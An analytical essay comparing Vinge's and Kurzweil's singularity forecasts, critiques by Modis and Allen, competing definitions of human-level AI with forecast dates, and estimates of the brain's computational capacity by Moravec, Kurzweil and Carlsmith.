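Vinge and Kurzweil both defined the technological singularity in their comments on *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a 2012 chapter by the physicist Theodore Modis. Vinge wrote that it "is exactly the rise, through technology, of superhuman intelligence". A primary definition for Kurzweil was a future time when people substantially enhance their intellects by merging with the intelligent technology they have created.

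Kurzweil has not been entirely consistent about the merger. In the questions and answers for his 2005 book, he called it "just the precursor" and placed his singularity at the point where unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress. That is closer to Vinge's view, but Kurzweil still doesn't think prediction fails there. In 2001 he wrote that people have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, and he expected the new intelligence to continue to represent human civilisation.

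This difference explains most of the gap between their dates. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that a computer which reaches human level "will necessarily soar past it". If that happens soon after 2029, superhuman intelligence will exist by about 2030, and the technological singularity will have happened by Vinge's definition, near the end of his window of 2005 to 2030. Kurzweil allows another fifteen years for machine intelligence to become vastly greater than all human intelligence and for people to merge with it.

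### Growth that becomes infinite and growth that doesn't

Some equations describe growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. If dx/dt = x, then x grows exponentially, doubling at equal intervals forever. If dx/dt = x², then x grows hyperbolically, following x = 1/(T − t), where the starting value determines T. If T is 45 years away, the first doubling takes 22.5 years, the second 11.25 and the third about 5.6. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 45 years, so x has no finite value at T.

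The table compares three curves that all start at 1 in 2000. The exponential doubles every 1.2 years, the rate Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000. The hyperbola becomes infinite in 2045.

| Year | Exponential | Kurzweil's double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 98,000 | 450,000 | 1.8 |
| 2044 | 9.7 × 10^10 | 3.6 × 10^14 | 45 |
| 2045 | 1.7 × 10^11 | 9.6 × 10^14 | infinite |
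| 2100 | 9.2 × 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^48 | no value |

Kurzweil's curve is far higher than the hyperbola until the very end, but nothing special happens to it in 2045. Its doubling time falls from about eleven months in 2023 to eight in 2045 and four in 2100, but never reaches zero.

Kurzweil noted in his appendix that even "the modest dW/dt = W²" produces a mathematical singularity, but he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and he thought the data fitted a double exponential. He also derived a double exponential by assuming that knowledge benefits from a network effect, so that dW/dt = W + W ln W (ln is the natural logarithm). The solution is W = exp(eᵗ), apart from a constant factor.

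The writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium, described Vinge's idea as a curve that seems to approach infinity. Replying to Kelly in 2006, Kurzweil said that discussions of infinity were not relevant and that his metaphor was the event horizon around a black hole, past which it is hard to see. He agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that its effect on the world changes. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand people cared, but growth from 10 million to 80 million nodes a decade later was transformative.

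This is a fair answer, but it makes the predicted date depend on the forecaster's judgment. The equation for a hyperbola includes T, the date at which the curve goes to infinity. An exponential or double exponential has no such date, so a forecaster has to choose a level that counts as transformative and find when the curve reaches it, as Kurzweil did to get 2045.

A trend can stop following a hyperbola long before the curve becomes infinite. World population followed one closely for centuries, then began to fall below it in the early 1970s.

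### Modis on S-curves

In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book for a forecasting journal, Modis (2006) objected that Kurzweil placed 2005 near the "knee" of an exponential, the point at which it begins to look explosive. An exponential has no such point. When Modis drew the same curve at four scales, the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

His main objection was that real growth never stays exponential. He thinks it follows the logistic curve, on which growth is proportional both to what a process has already achieved and to what remains before a ceiling:

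X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))).

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Early on, this S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential. When the S-curve reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 per cent higher.

Modis (2012) tried to derive a limit on future growth from this. He looked at American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip, and judged that each began to seriously affect society at between 7 and 13 per cent of its ceiling. If computing was near that stage, it could grow by a factor of 14 at most. His earlier review had allowed a factor of up to 100. Modis calculated that even if Kurzweil's trend held until 2045, computing power would level off at about 10^25 FLOP/s, whereas Kurzweil expected it eventually to reach 10^50.

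This limit doesn't hold for computing. In his published reply to the chapter, Kurzweil noted that the price-performance of computing had improved several billion times since he was an undergraduate. Governments and companies already depended on computers then, so computing had serious effects at far less than a tenth of its later level. Modis's curve for transistors levels off by the late 2020s because he assumed a ceiling when he fitted it, so the curve isn't evidence of where the ceiling is.

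More broadly, Kurzweil replied that Modis had attacked a claim he never made. Many of the chapter's examples of slowing growth, such as deaths from AIDS and car accidents, have nothing to do with information technology. Kurzweil had already written that each paradigm follows an S-curve, and he claimed that calculations per second per dollar keep growing from one paradigm to the next. But Modis argued that a series of small S-curves can itself form a large one, as happened with the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries and then ended.

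Both men therefore accept that there is a limit, but they disagree about how high it is. Modis gave no independent estimate for computing as a whole. Kurzweil used the physics of computation to argue that "trillions fold improvement" remained. By his own formula, counting from 2012, a trillionfold improvement would be used up by about 2046, and a ten-trillionfold improvement by about 2048. If his estimate is right, computing could keep improving at his predicted rate until 2045, but the estimate doesn't support his 2001 claim that computing would not approach its physical limits this century.

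### The choice of milestones

Early in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil presents a graph of major events from the Big Bang to the internet, with less and less time between them. He drew it from fifteen lists, which he treated as independent. Modis, who had collected the data for his own articles, said they were not. A Nobel laureate had supplied one list without dates, so Modis added them. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one came from a homework assignment that a biology professor had posted online. The fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others.

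Modis grouped 302 events into 28 milestones. He assumed they were all equally important and measured the change each one brought by how soon the next followed. He fitted an exponential and a logistic pattern to these changes. The exponential pattern put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 a new one would come every six days, and less than a year later change would become infinite.

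An exponential can't normally reach infinity in a finite time, but Kurzweil's milestone curve can because it is exponential in the number of milestones, not in time. Each milestone multiplies the rate of change by about 2.1, and the higher rate makes the next milestone arrive sooner. The rate therefore grows in proportion to its own square, which is the hyperbolic equation again. Extended this way, Kurzweil's graph of milestones implies a true mathematical singularity, while his graph of computing prices does not.

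Events have not followed the exponential version. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis found no milestones matching its first three predictions, which he now dated to 2008, 2015 and 2018. The logistic version had put the next milestone in 2033. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts artificial intelligence as a milestone already reached, about as important as the internet, and expects the next around 2050 to 2052. His logistic forecast was therefore too slow, though less wrong than the exponential one. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) still expects the rapid rise in novelty to begin slowing soon.

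I find neither forecast easy to trust.

 

Modis himself suggested that the acceleration might be an illusion. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so any list of important events will include too many recent ones. A woman told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. This doubt applies to his logistic curve as much as to the exponential.

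This objection weakens Kurzweil's dates less, because he bases 2045 on the price of computing. He told Kelly that the milestone graphs show only that change has accelerated, and that graphs with two logarithmic axes should not be extended into the future. The objection does remove support for the broader claim that one law covers both biological evolution and computers.

### The complexity brake

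Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's forecast in October 2011, focusing on the software it would require. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level artificial intelligence needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get that software from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, by duplicating brains, or by creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045, because neuroscience had only begun to explain the brain and would have to speed up massively.

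They also gave a reason to expect the opposite, which they called the "complexity brake". The more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. They wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). They were in effect denying Kurzweil's second equation. If each discovery about the brain makes the next one harder, knowledge can grow much more slowly than computing power, as in the square-root case.

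In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and had not addressed the arguments in his 2005 book. One of those arguments, which he had also put to Kelly, bears directly on the complexity brake. Kurzweil calculated that the genome, which contains the brain's design, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information once repetition is removed. He concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the brain that grows from it.

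The argument is partly right. Even 100 million bytes is less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit for each of 10^14 synapses, so the genome cannot specify each synapse. It must contain general rules for growing them, and researchers might learn those rules without cataloguing every variation. But a short set of instructions can be very hard to work out from its results. The genome also leaves out what a brain learns after birth, and it operates inside living cells, whose chemistry researchers would also have to understand.

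In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil cites an example as evidence that software improves quickly. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Of this 43-million-fold gain, faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. The example shows that software need not lag behind hardware, but it concerns a problem that mathematicians could already state exactly. Nobody can yet state exactly what a program must do to reproduce a human mind.

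The brake also affects some of Allen and Greaves's routes more than others. Anyone duplicating a brain has to capture its variation, whether or not they understand it, but engineers building a machine from scratch to match what people do can ignore that variation. Slow progress in neuroscience is therefore a much weaker argument against Kurzweil's 2029 prediction than against a simulated brain.

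## What counts as matching or exceeding a human

Whether Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 has come true depends on what a machine has to do to equal a person, and forecasters define that so differently that a machine can meet one definition and fail all the others. Some definitions are based only on the computer's hardware, and others on what the machine can do. Definitions of brain emulation also include what happens inside the model.

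### Hardware parity

To test for hardware parity, a forecaster estimates how many useful operations a human brain does per second and compares the figure with a computer's measured speed. An idle supercomputer can pass, because the definition doesn't require it to be running a program.

The word "useful" is hard to apply to a brain. Neurons don't carry out instructions, so nobody can count a brain's operations as they would a processor's. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed is a hundred times Moravec's, which adds nearly seven years to the date when computers match it if computing power doubles every year.

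Simulating the brain's individual neurons takes far more computing power. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10 exaFLOP/s, or 10^19 operations per second. That is a thousand times Kurzweil's figure and roughly 100,000 times Moravec's, so a computer could pass hardware parity by either estimate and still be much too slow for the simulation. The simulation would also need one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). Zanichelli and colleagues consider the main bottlenecks to be memory and the speed of moving data between processors, neither of which is measured by hardware parity.

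### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

The date when a machine matches human performance depends on which tasks it has to do as well as people. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, the task is conversation. Judges exchange typed messages with people and with a computer, and the computer succeeds if the judges can't reliably identify it. Turing didn't say how long the conversations should last or how expert the judges should be.

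Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor had to specify these details when they bet on the test in 2002. Kapor bet that "By 2029 no computer — or machine intelligence — will have passed the Turing test," as quoted in *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

The rules are in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*. A committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial. The foils try to seem as human as possible, and all four candidates may invent their life histories. The computer must then pass two tests:

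1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two foils.

A computer can fail on the ranking even if all three judges call it human. If two judges rank it last, its median rank is 1, which is lower than every foil's median because only one judge's last place is left for a foil. The rules also require at least three trials in a session but don't say how many the computer has to pass.

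Two hours of questioning by a determined judge is much harder to pass than a short chat. In 2014 some people claimed a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, but Kurzweil found it lacking and did not say he had won the bet. He expects a long period of dubious claims before a program really passes.

A machine could still win without being able to do most jobs, since no conversation lasts more than two hours and the judges see only text. A machine with abilities far beyond a person's would have to hide them, because instant answers to hard sums would show that it was not human. The rules exclude biological neurons from the computer but explicitly permit nonbiological emulations of them. A simulated brain could therefore enter, but a win would not show whether the winner contained anything like a brain.

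*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) put the bet to forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. In October 2025 they gave the computer an 85 per cent chance of passing before 2030. Their median date for an AI to pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test was May 2029, so they expected the bet to be close.

### Every task and every occupation

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks some of them when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better" and more cheaply than human workers. It asks the others about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what machines could do, not what employers have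 adopted.

The newest results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, researchers saw a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of full automation by 2098.

These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Yet researchers expected machines to reach the second milestone 56 years after the first, and in the 2023 survey the gap was 69 years. AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large. One possible reason is that "every task" brings to mind separate, well-defined assignments, while "every occupation" makes people think of the job that would be automated last. We therefore can't take either date as what researchers believe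 about a single, clearly understood event.

AI Impacts collected the survey answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Only about a tenth of the researchers it invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, warns that surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field.

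The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) leaves out physical work. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting. It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
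2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The standard is how professionals performed in 2025, so it doesn't rise as they improve. No person comes close to meeting it, because nobody is in the top tenth of lawyers, accountants and engineers at once. A machine that met it would match professionals in each occupation but exceed every human in breadth. It might still fail the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, because the judges could easily tell it was a machine.

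The institute asked how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and in what year they would agree, rather than when the system will first exist. In April and May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 per cent chance. The median expert gave the year 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees this century, and there is a one-in-five chance that it never does. On the same assumption, experts put a 75 per cent chance on 2065 or earlier. Combined, these median answers give only a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and a 50 per cent chance by about 2057. The institute also describes the target differently in a footnote, as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is much harder than beating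 the 90th percentile, so it isn't entirely clear which standard the panel had in mind.

### Weakly general and general AI on Metaculus

Metaculus has questions about two systems, each of which has to pass a fixed list of tests. For the first, "weakly general AI", *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* deliberately sets a lower bar than equality with people. A single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen.

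The text reproduced in *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires "a single unified software system" that can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. The system must also answer expert questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car.

Results on fixed tests are easier to judge than a panel's opinion, but the tests can be too strict or too lenient. The robot requirement could delay the date until long after software had taken over most office work. No test on the list takes weeks or requires an original discovery, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to replace a scientist.

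In late October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system. The forecasts for the weaker system included a 25% chance that it would arrive before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters had probably not updated their forecasts, or thought that an existing system would qualify.

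### A well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with one person instead of a whole workforce, defining AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how people's scores on different tests correlate. The paper selects ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

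| Ability (each out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

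The zeros for storing memories matter most, because neither model, as tested, could keep learning from its experiences and retain what it had learned, as every healthy adult does. A model with this gap could still score 90 per cent if it had full marks on everything else. Equal weights make the total easy to calculate, but the total doesn't show how useful a system is or how soon it will gain the missing points. Going from 57 to 67 per cent could be easy or very hard, depending on which abilities improve.

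The tests also reveal less about machines than about people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a short test can indicate a lot about a person. A machine can be excellent at mathematics and hopeless at remembering a conversation, so its score on one test is a weaker guide to its other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues partly deal with this by testing narrow abilities separately. They also exclude physical skills and specialised job knowledge, and they say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. A machine could therefore reach 100 per cent without meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, because a well-educated adult isn't an expert in every profession.

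### Simulation and emulation

All these definitions of performance parity ignore how a machine works inside, but brain emulation depends on those inner workings. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, write that "a simulation mimics the outward results, an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics". A program could simulate a pocket calculator by looking up the same answers in a stored multiplication table, whereas an emulation would reproduce each step in the calculator's chip.

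They also state the difference mathematically. Suppose the brain is in state x(t) at time t and receives input I. Its next state and its output are

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

Here f is the rule that changes the brain's state, and g is the rule that turns the state into outward activity. A computer model with state X(t) and rule F is a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the brain, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

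No model of a brain is likely to meet the strict version. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until two copies behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest accepting a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own random noise. Such a model would do something the original brain might have done, but it would not predict exactly what that brain does next. This makes an emulation harder to check, because a mismatch with the original doesn't prove the model is wrong.

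Sandberg and Bostrom set out success criteria for emulation in six levels:

- **Level 1:** a parts list of everything in the brain at a given size, with its properties and interactions, and a complete three-dimensional scan.
- **Level 2:** a brain database that combines the scan with the parts list.
- **Level 3:** a functional brain emulation, which produces basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness.
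- **Level 4:** a species-generic emulation, with the full range of human behaviour and ability to learn.
- **Level 5:** an individual emulation, which is more like one particular brain than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills.
- **Level 6:** an emulation that can fill a social role such as a normal job, has conscious experience like the original's, or really is the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom list these as separate criteria.

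Sandberg and Bostrom's levels 1 and 2 consist of data, not a running emulation. A model at level 3 could spend all its time in deep sleep and never answer a question. The emulation first behaves like a person at level 4, where it should pass a fair Turing test and do well on the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, including the one for storing memories. It still might not reach the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, because a copy of an ordinary person would be no better than that person at most jobs. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly leave aside level 6, which concerns whether an emulation can do a person's job, is conscious, and is the same person as the original. An employer could judge the first, but there is no agreed test for the other two.

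Zanichelli and colleagues list what a model must have to count as a minimal brain emulation. It must cover approximately all neurons, and its wiring must be constrained by an accurate connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. It must represent the different types of cell, model each neuron in at least as much detail as a point neuron, and run at the timescale of spikes. They count a brain as "whole" if the model includes at least 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the volume.

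For a human brain of 86 billion neurons, the 5 per cent allowance is 4.3 billion, more than a quarter of the number in the cerebral cortex. The condition on volume limits how much of any one region a model could leave out. A model could include everything on the list and still fail Sandberg and Bostrom's test of behaviour at level 4 if point neurons turn out to be too simple.

### How much the wording moves the date

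The table lists the forecasters' median dates in order. The institute's two dates are conditional on its panel agreeing before 2100.

| What has to happen | Forecasters and date of the forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI passes its four tests | Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| An AI passes a long adversarial Turing test | Metaculus, October 2025 | May 2029 |
| The first general AI system passes its tests, including the robot test | Metaculus, October 2026 | November 2030 |
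| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Most of the panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047 |
| The same | Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | 2050 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2098 |

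The dates are as much as 71 years apart, but the wording explains only part of this gap. The institute's definition is easier to meet than the one for high-level machine intelligence because it leaves out physical work, ignores a tenth of the tasks in each job and allows a machine to cost five times as much as a person. Its experts also answered more than a year later, after further progress, yet their date is eight years after the one from AI Impacts. The two groups may hold different views, and a panel might take years after AGI exists to agree that it does.

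Forecasts also depend on when they are made. On 20 June 2026 the median forecasts on Metaculus were June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for the first general AI system. By late October they had moved earlier by about ten months and 27 months respectively. The definitions were the same, so the forecasters had changed their minds.

Under a looser definition, the event may already have happened. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. Nearly half of this small sample therefore put AGI no later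 than 2028.

None of these dates is for brain emulation. On Metaculus, forecasters gave a 0.5 per cent chance that mind uploading will come before AGI, and a 4.5 per cent chance that it will have happened within five years after AGI. Fewer than a hundred people answered each question, so the exact figures mean little, but the forecasters clearly expected machines to match people long before anyone copies a human brain.

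Another Metaculus question comes closer to Vinge's superhuman intelligence. Its median forecast is that the first superintelligent AI will follow weakly general AI by 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Different people answered the two questions, and a superintelligent program might not be able to assemble a model car. Even so, the dates show that a computer can exceed a human under one definition before it matches one under another.

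### One AI model and one brain simulation

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good test of the definitions because people disagree about whether it counts as AGI. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era. The table compares it with a human-scale brain simulation, which has about as many model neurons as a human brain has real ones. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such simulations as feasibility tests on supercomputers.

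| Definition | GPT-6 Astra | Human-scale brain simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware parity, by Moravec's or Kurzweil's figure | Yes, for the data centres that run it | Yes, for a leading supercomputer |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Unproven without a session under the rules | No, it cannot converse |
| High-level machine intelligence | No, "every task" includes physical ones | No |
| Full automation of labour | No | No |
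| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | No verdict, since the panel's spring survey came before its release | No |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Question still open in late October 2026 | No |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Question still open in late October 2026 | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | No published score | No, it cannot take the tests |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, levels 3 to 5 | No, it isn't a model of a brain | No, it has no complete brain database behind it |
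| Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum | No, for the same reason | No, it has no human connectome |

Several of the entries for Astra are undecided because nobody has run the required test. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, so their 57 per cent for GPT-5 is out of date as a measure of the best models. A long, impressive conversation with Astra wouldn't settle the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, because they agreed to formal trials with human foils.

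The simulation falls short more clearly. It can have enough neurons, and point neurons are allowed, but researchers have mapped only about 0.00007 per cent of a human brain at the level of synapses, so modellers have to fill in nearly all of the detailed wiring from averages and assumptions. A faster computer could run the same model more quickly or with more detailed neurons, but the wiring data would still be missing.

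## How much computation the human brain performs

Every estimate of the brain's speed depends on what the estimator chooses to count, because the brain has no published specifications as a computer does. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, thought that neither MIPS nor FLOP/s quite suited the brain, and suggested synapse operations per second as one alternative. That unit leaves open how many computer instructions are equivalent to one synapse operation.

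Comparing brains with computers also gives very different answers depending on which is imitating the other. Moravec estimated that a computer would need 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, to imitate a person, but that a person imitating a computer manages less than one instruction per second.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software, rather than what is "equivalent" to a brain. He wrote his report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), he compares the problem to building a bridge out of bricks when the only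 existing bridge is made of steel. No number of bricks is equivalent to the steel bridge, but a builder can work out how many would do the same job, though a cleverer design might need far fewer.

Estimates of this kind therefore give an amount of computing that is probably sufficient, but the true minimum could be much lower. John McCarthy believed that the 1 MIPS machines of the 1970s were already fast enough. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he also doubted that the field's existing ideas would be enough even with a billion times more processing power. Studying the brain can't prove him wrong about the minimum, because the best program might work nothing like a brain.

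### Scaling up from the retina

Carlsmith calls one approach the functional method. It starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up to the whole. Moravec chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is unusually well understood and he had spent years writing robot vision programs that did something similar. His 1998 calculation has four steps:

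1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which reports differences in light over space or time in one small patch of the image. The retina therefore makes about a million edge and motion detections per image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 100 million for the whole image.
3. The retina handles about ten images per second, so matching it takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
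4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should take about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The calculation has the advantage of starting from programs that worked. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith notes that it can also anticipate motion, signal that an expected stimulus is missing, and adapt to different lighting, so a billion instructions per second may be too few to match it.

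The fourth step is less certain, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. The retina is more specialised than most of the brain, changes less with experience, and has to fit inside an eye. Carlsmith considered scaling by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, which gave factors from 1,000 to a million. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by these factors gives between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

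Moravec raised his own estimate twice within this range. In the early 1970s, according to his account of his predictions, he compared the number of switching operations in the brain with the number in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. For his 1998 calculations he scaled by volume instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

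The last change is reasonable, since a larger neuron usually has room for more synapses, but it raised the estimate tenfold without any new information about what the retina or the brain does. The 1980s figure is also hard to reproduce. Moravec's 1998 counts of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain give a ratio of only 1,000 and a total of 10^12, so he must have counted neurons differently in the earlier calculation.

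Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, had already made a similar estimate for vision as a whole. He assumed that the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, works as intensively as the retina and is a thousand times as deep as the layer that performs one simple operation. At ten images per second, human vision would apply 10,000 such operations per second, each to a whole picture of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard computer in artificial intelligence research, took at least 160 seconds to do one. It was therefore 1.6 million times too slow, though he reduced this to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

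If the PDP-10 is treated as a 1 MIPS machine, Moravec's unreduced figure for vision alone is about 1.6 × 10^12 instructions per second. Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex has roughly 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10^13 to 10^14. This is close to Moravec's later results but doesn't independently confirm them, because he also assumed here that the rest of the visual system computes like the retina.

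### Moravec's two cross-checks

Moravec used Deep Blue to test the estimate on something other than vision. Deep Blue played chess about as well as Garry Kasparov. Its chess chips were equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the speed Moravec estimated for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best human player ever, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of a thirtieth. If so, Kasparov's whole brain would be equivalent to about 100 million MIPS.

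This is weak support, because nobody has measured how efficiently a grandmaster's brain plays chess, and a thirtieth is plausible mainly because it gives the expected answer. An efficiency of one in 3,000 seems no less plausible, since human brains did not evolve to play chess, and it would put the brain at about 10^16 instructions per second. Deep Blue also searched far more moves than any person could, so its speed may reflect its method more than the difficulty of chess.

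The other check uses memory. Moravec noticed that computers throughout history had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, because machines with much less could run only small programs and machines with much more were annoyingly slow. He supposed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes. The brain would then have the same ratio of memory to speed as a computer.

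The match depends on the assumption of one byte, which Moravec introduced with the words "lets say". He acknowledged that fast video processors and flight controllers have much less memory for their speed, so the ratio isn't a law of computing. He suggested that people configure computers to run at human speeds, which might explain a real match but doesn't make the match good evidence for 10^14 instructions per second.

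### Kurzweil's figures for a working copy and for one person

In 2001, Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The 200 is close to the fastest rate at which he thought a connection could work, so multiplying by it treats every connection as busy all the time.

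By 2005 he was relying on working simulations of brain regions, in the same way as Moravec. He used three:

- Moravec's retina, scaled up by weight. Kurzweil counted only the fifth of the retina's depth that processes images, which weighs about 0.02 grams, or a 75,000th of the brain. This gives about 10^14 instructions per second.
- A program by Lloyd Watts that locates sounds as well as people do, using 10^11 calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain again needs about 10^14.
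- A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, made at the University of Texas, which used 10^8 calculations per second. At 10,000 for each neuron, 100 billion neurons need 10^15.

Kurzweil found it encouraging that the three estimates roughly agreed, and then adopted 10^16 to be conservative. Their agreement is some evidence that they are right, because they are based on regions with different functions. But each simulation reproduces only what its programmers knew the region does, so all three estimates could be too low for the same reason. The sound estimate could instead be too high, because it assumes the region makes up "at least" a certain share of the brain, and a larger share would mean a smaller total.

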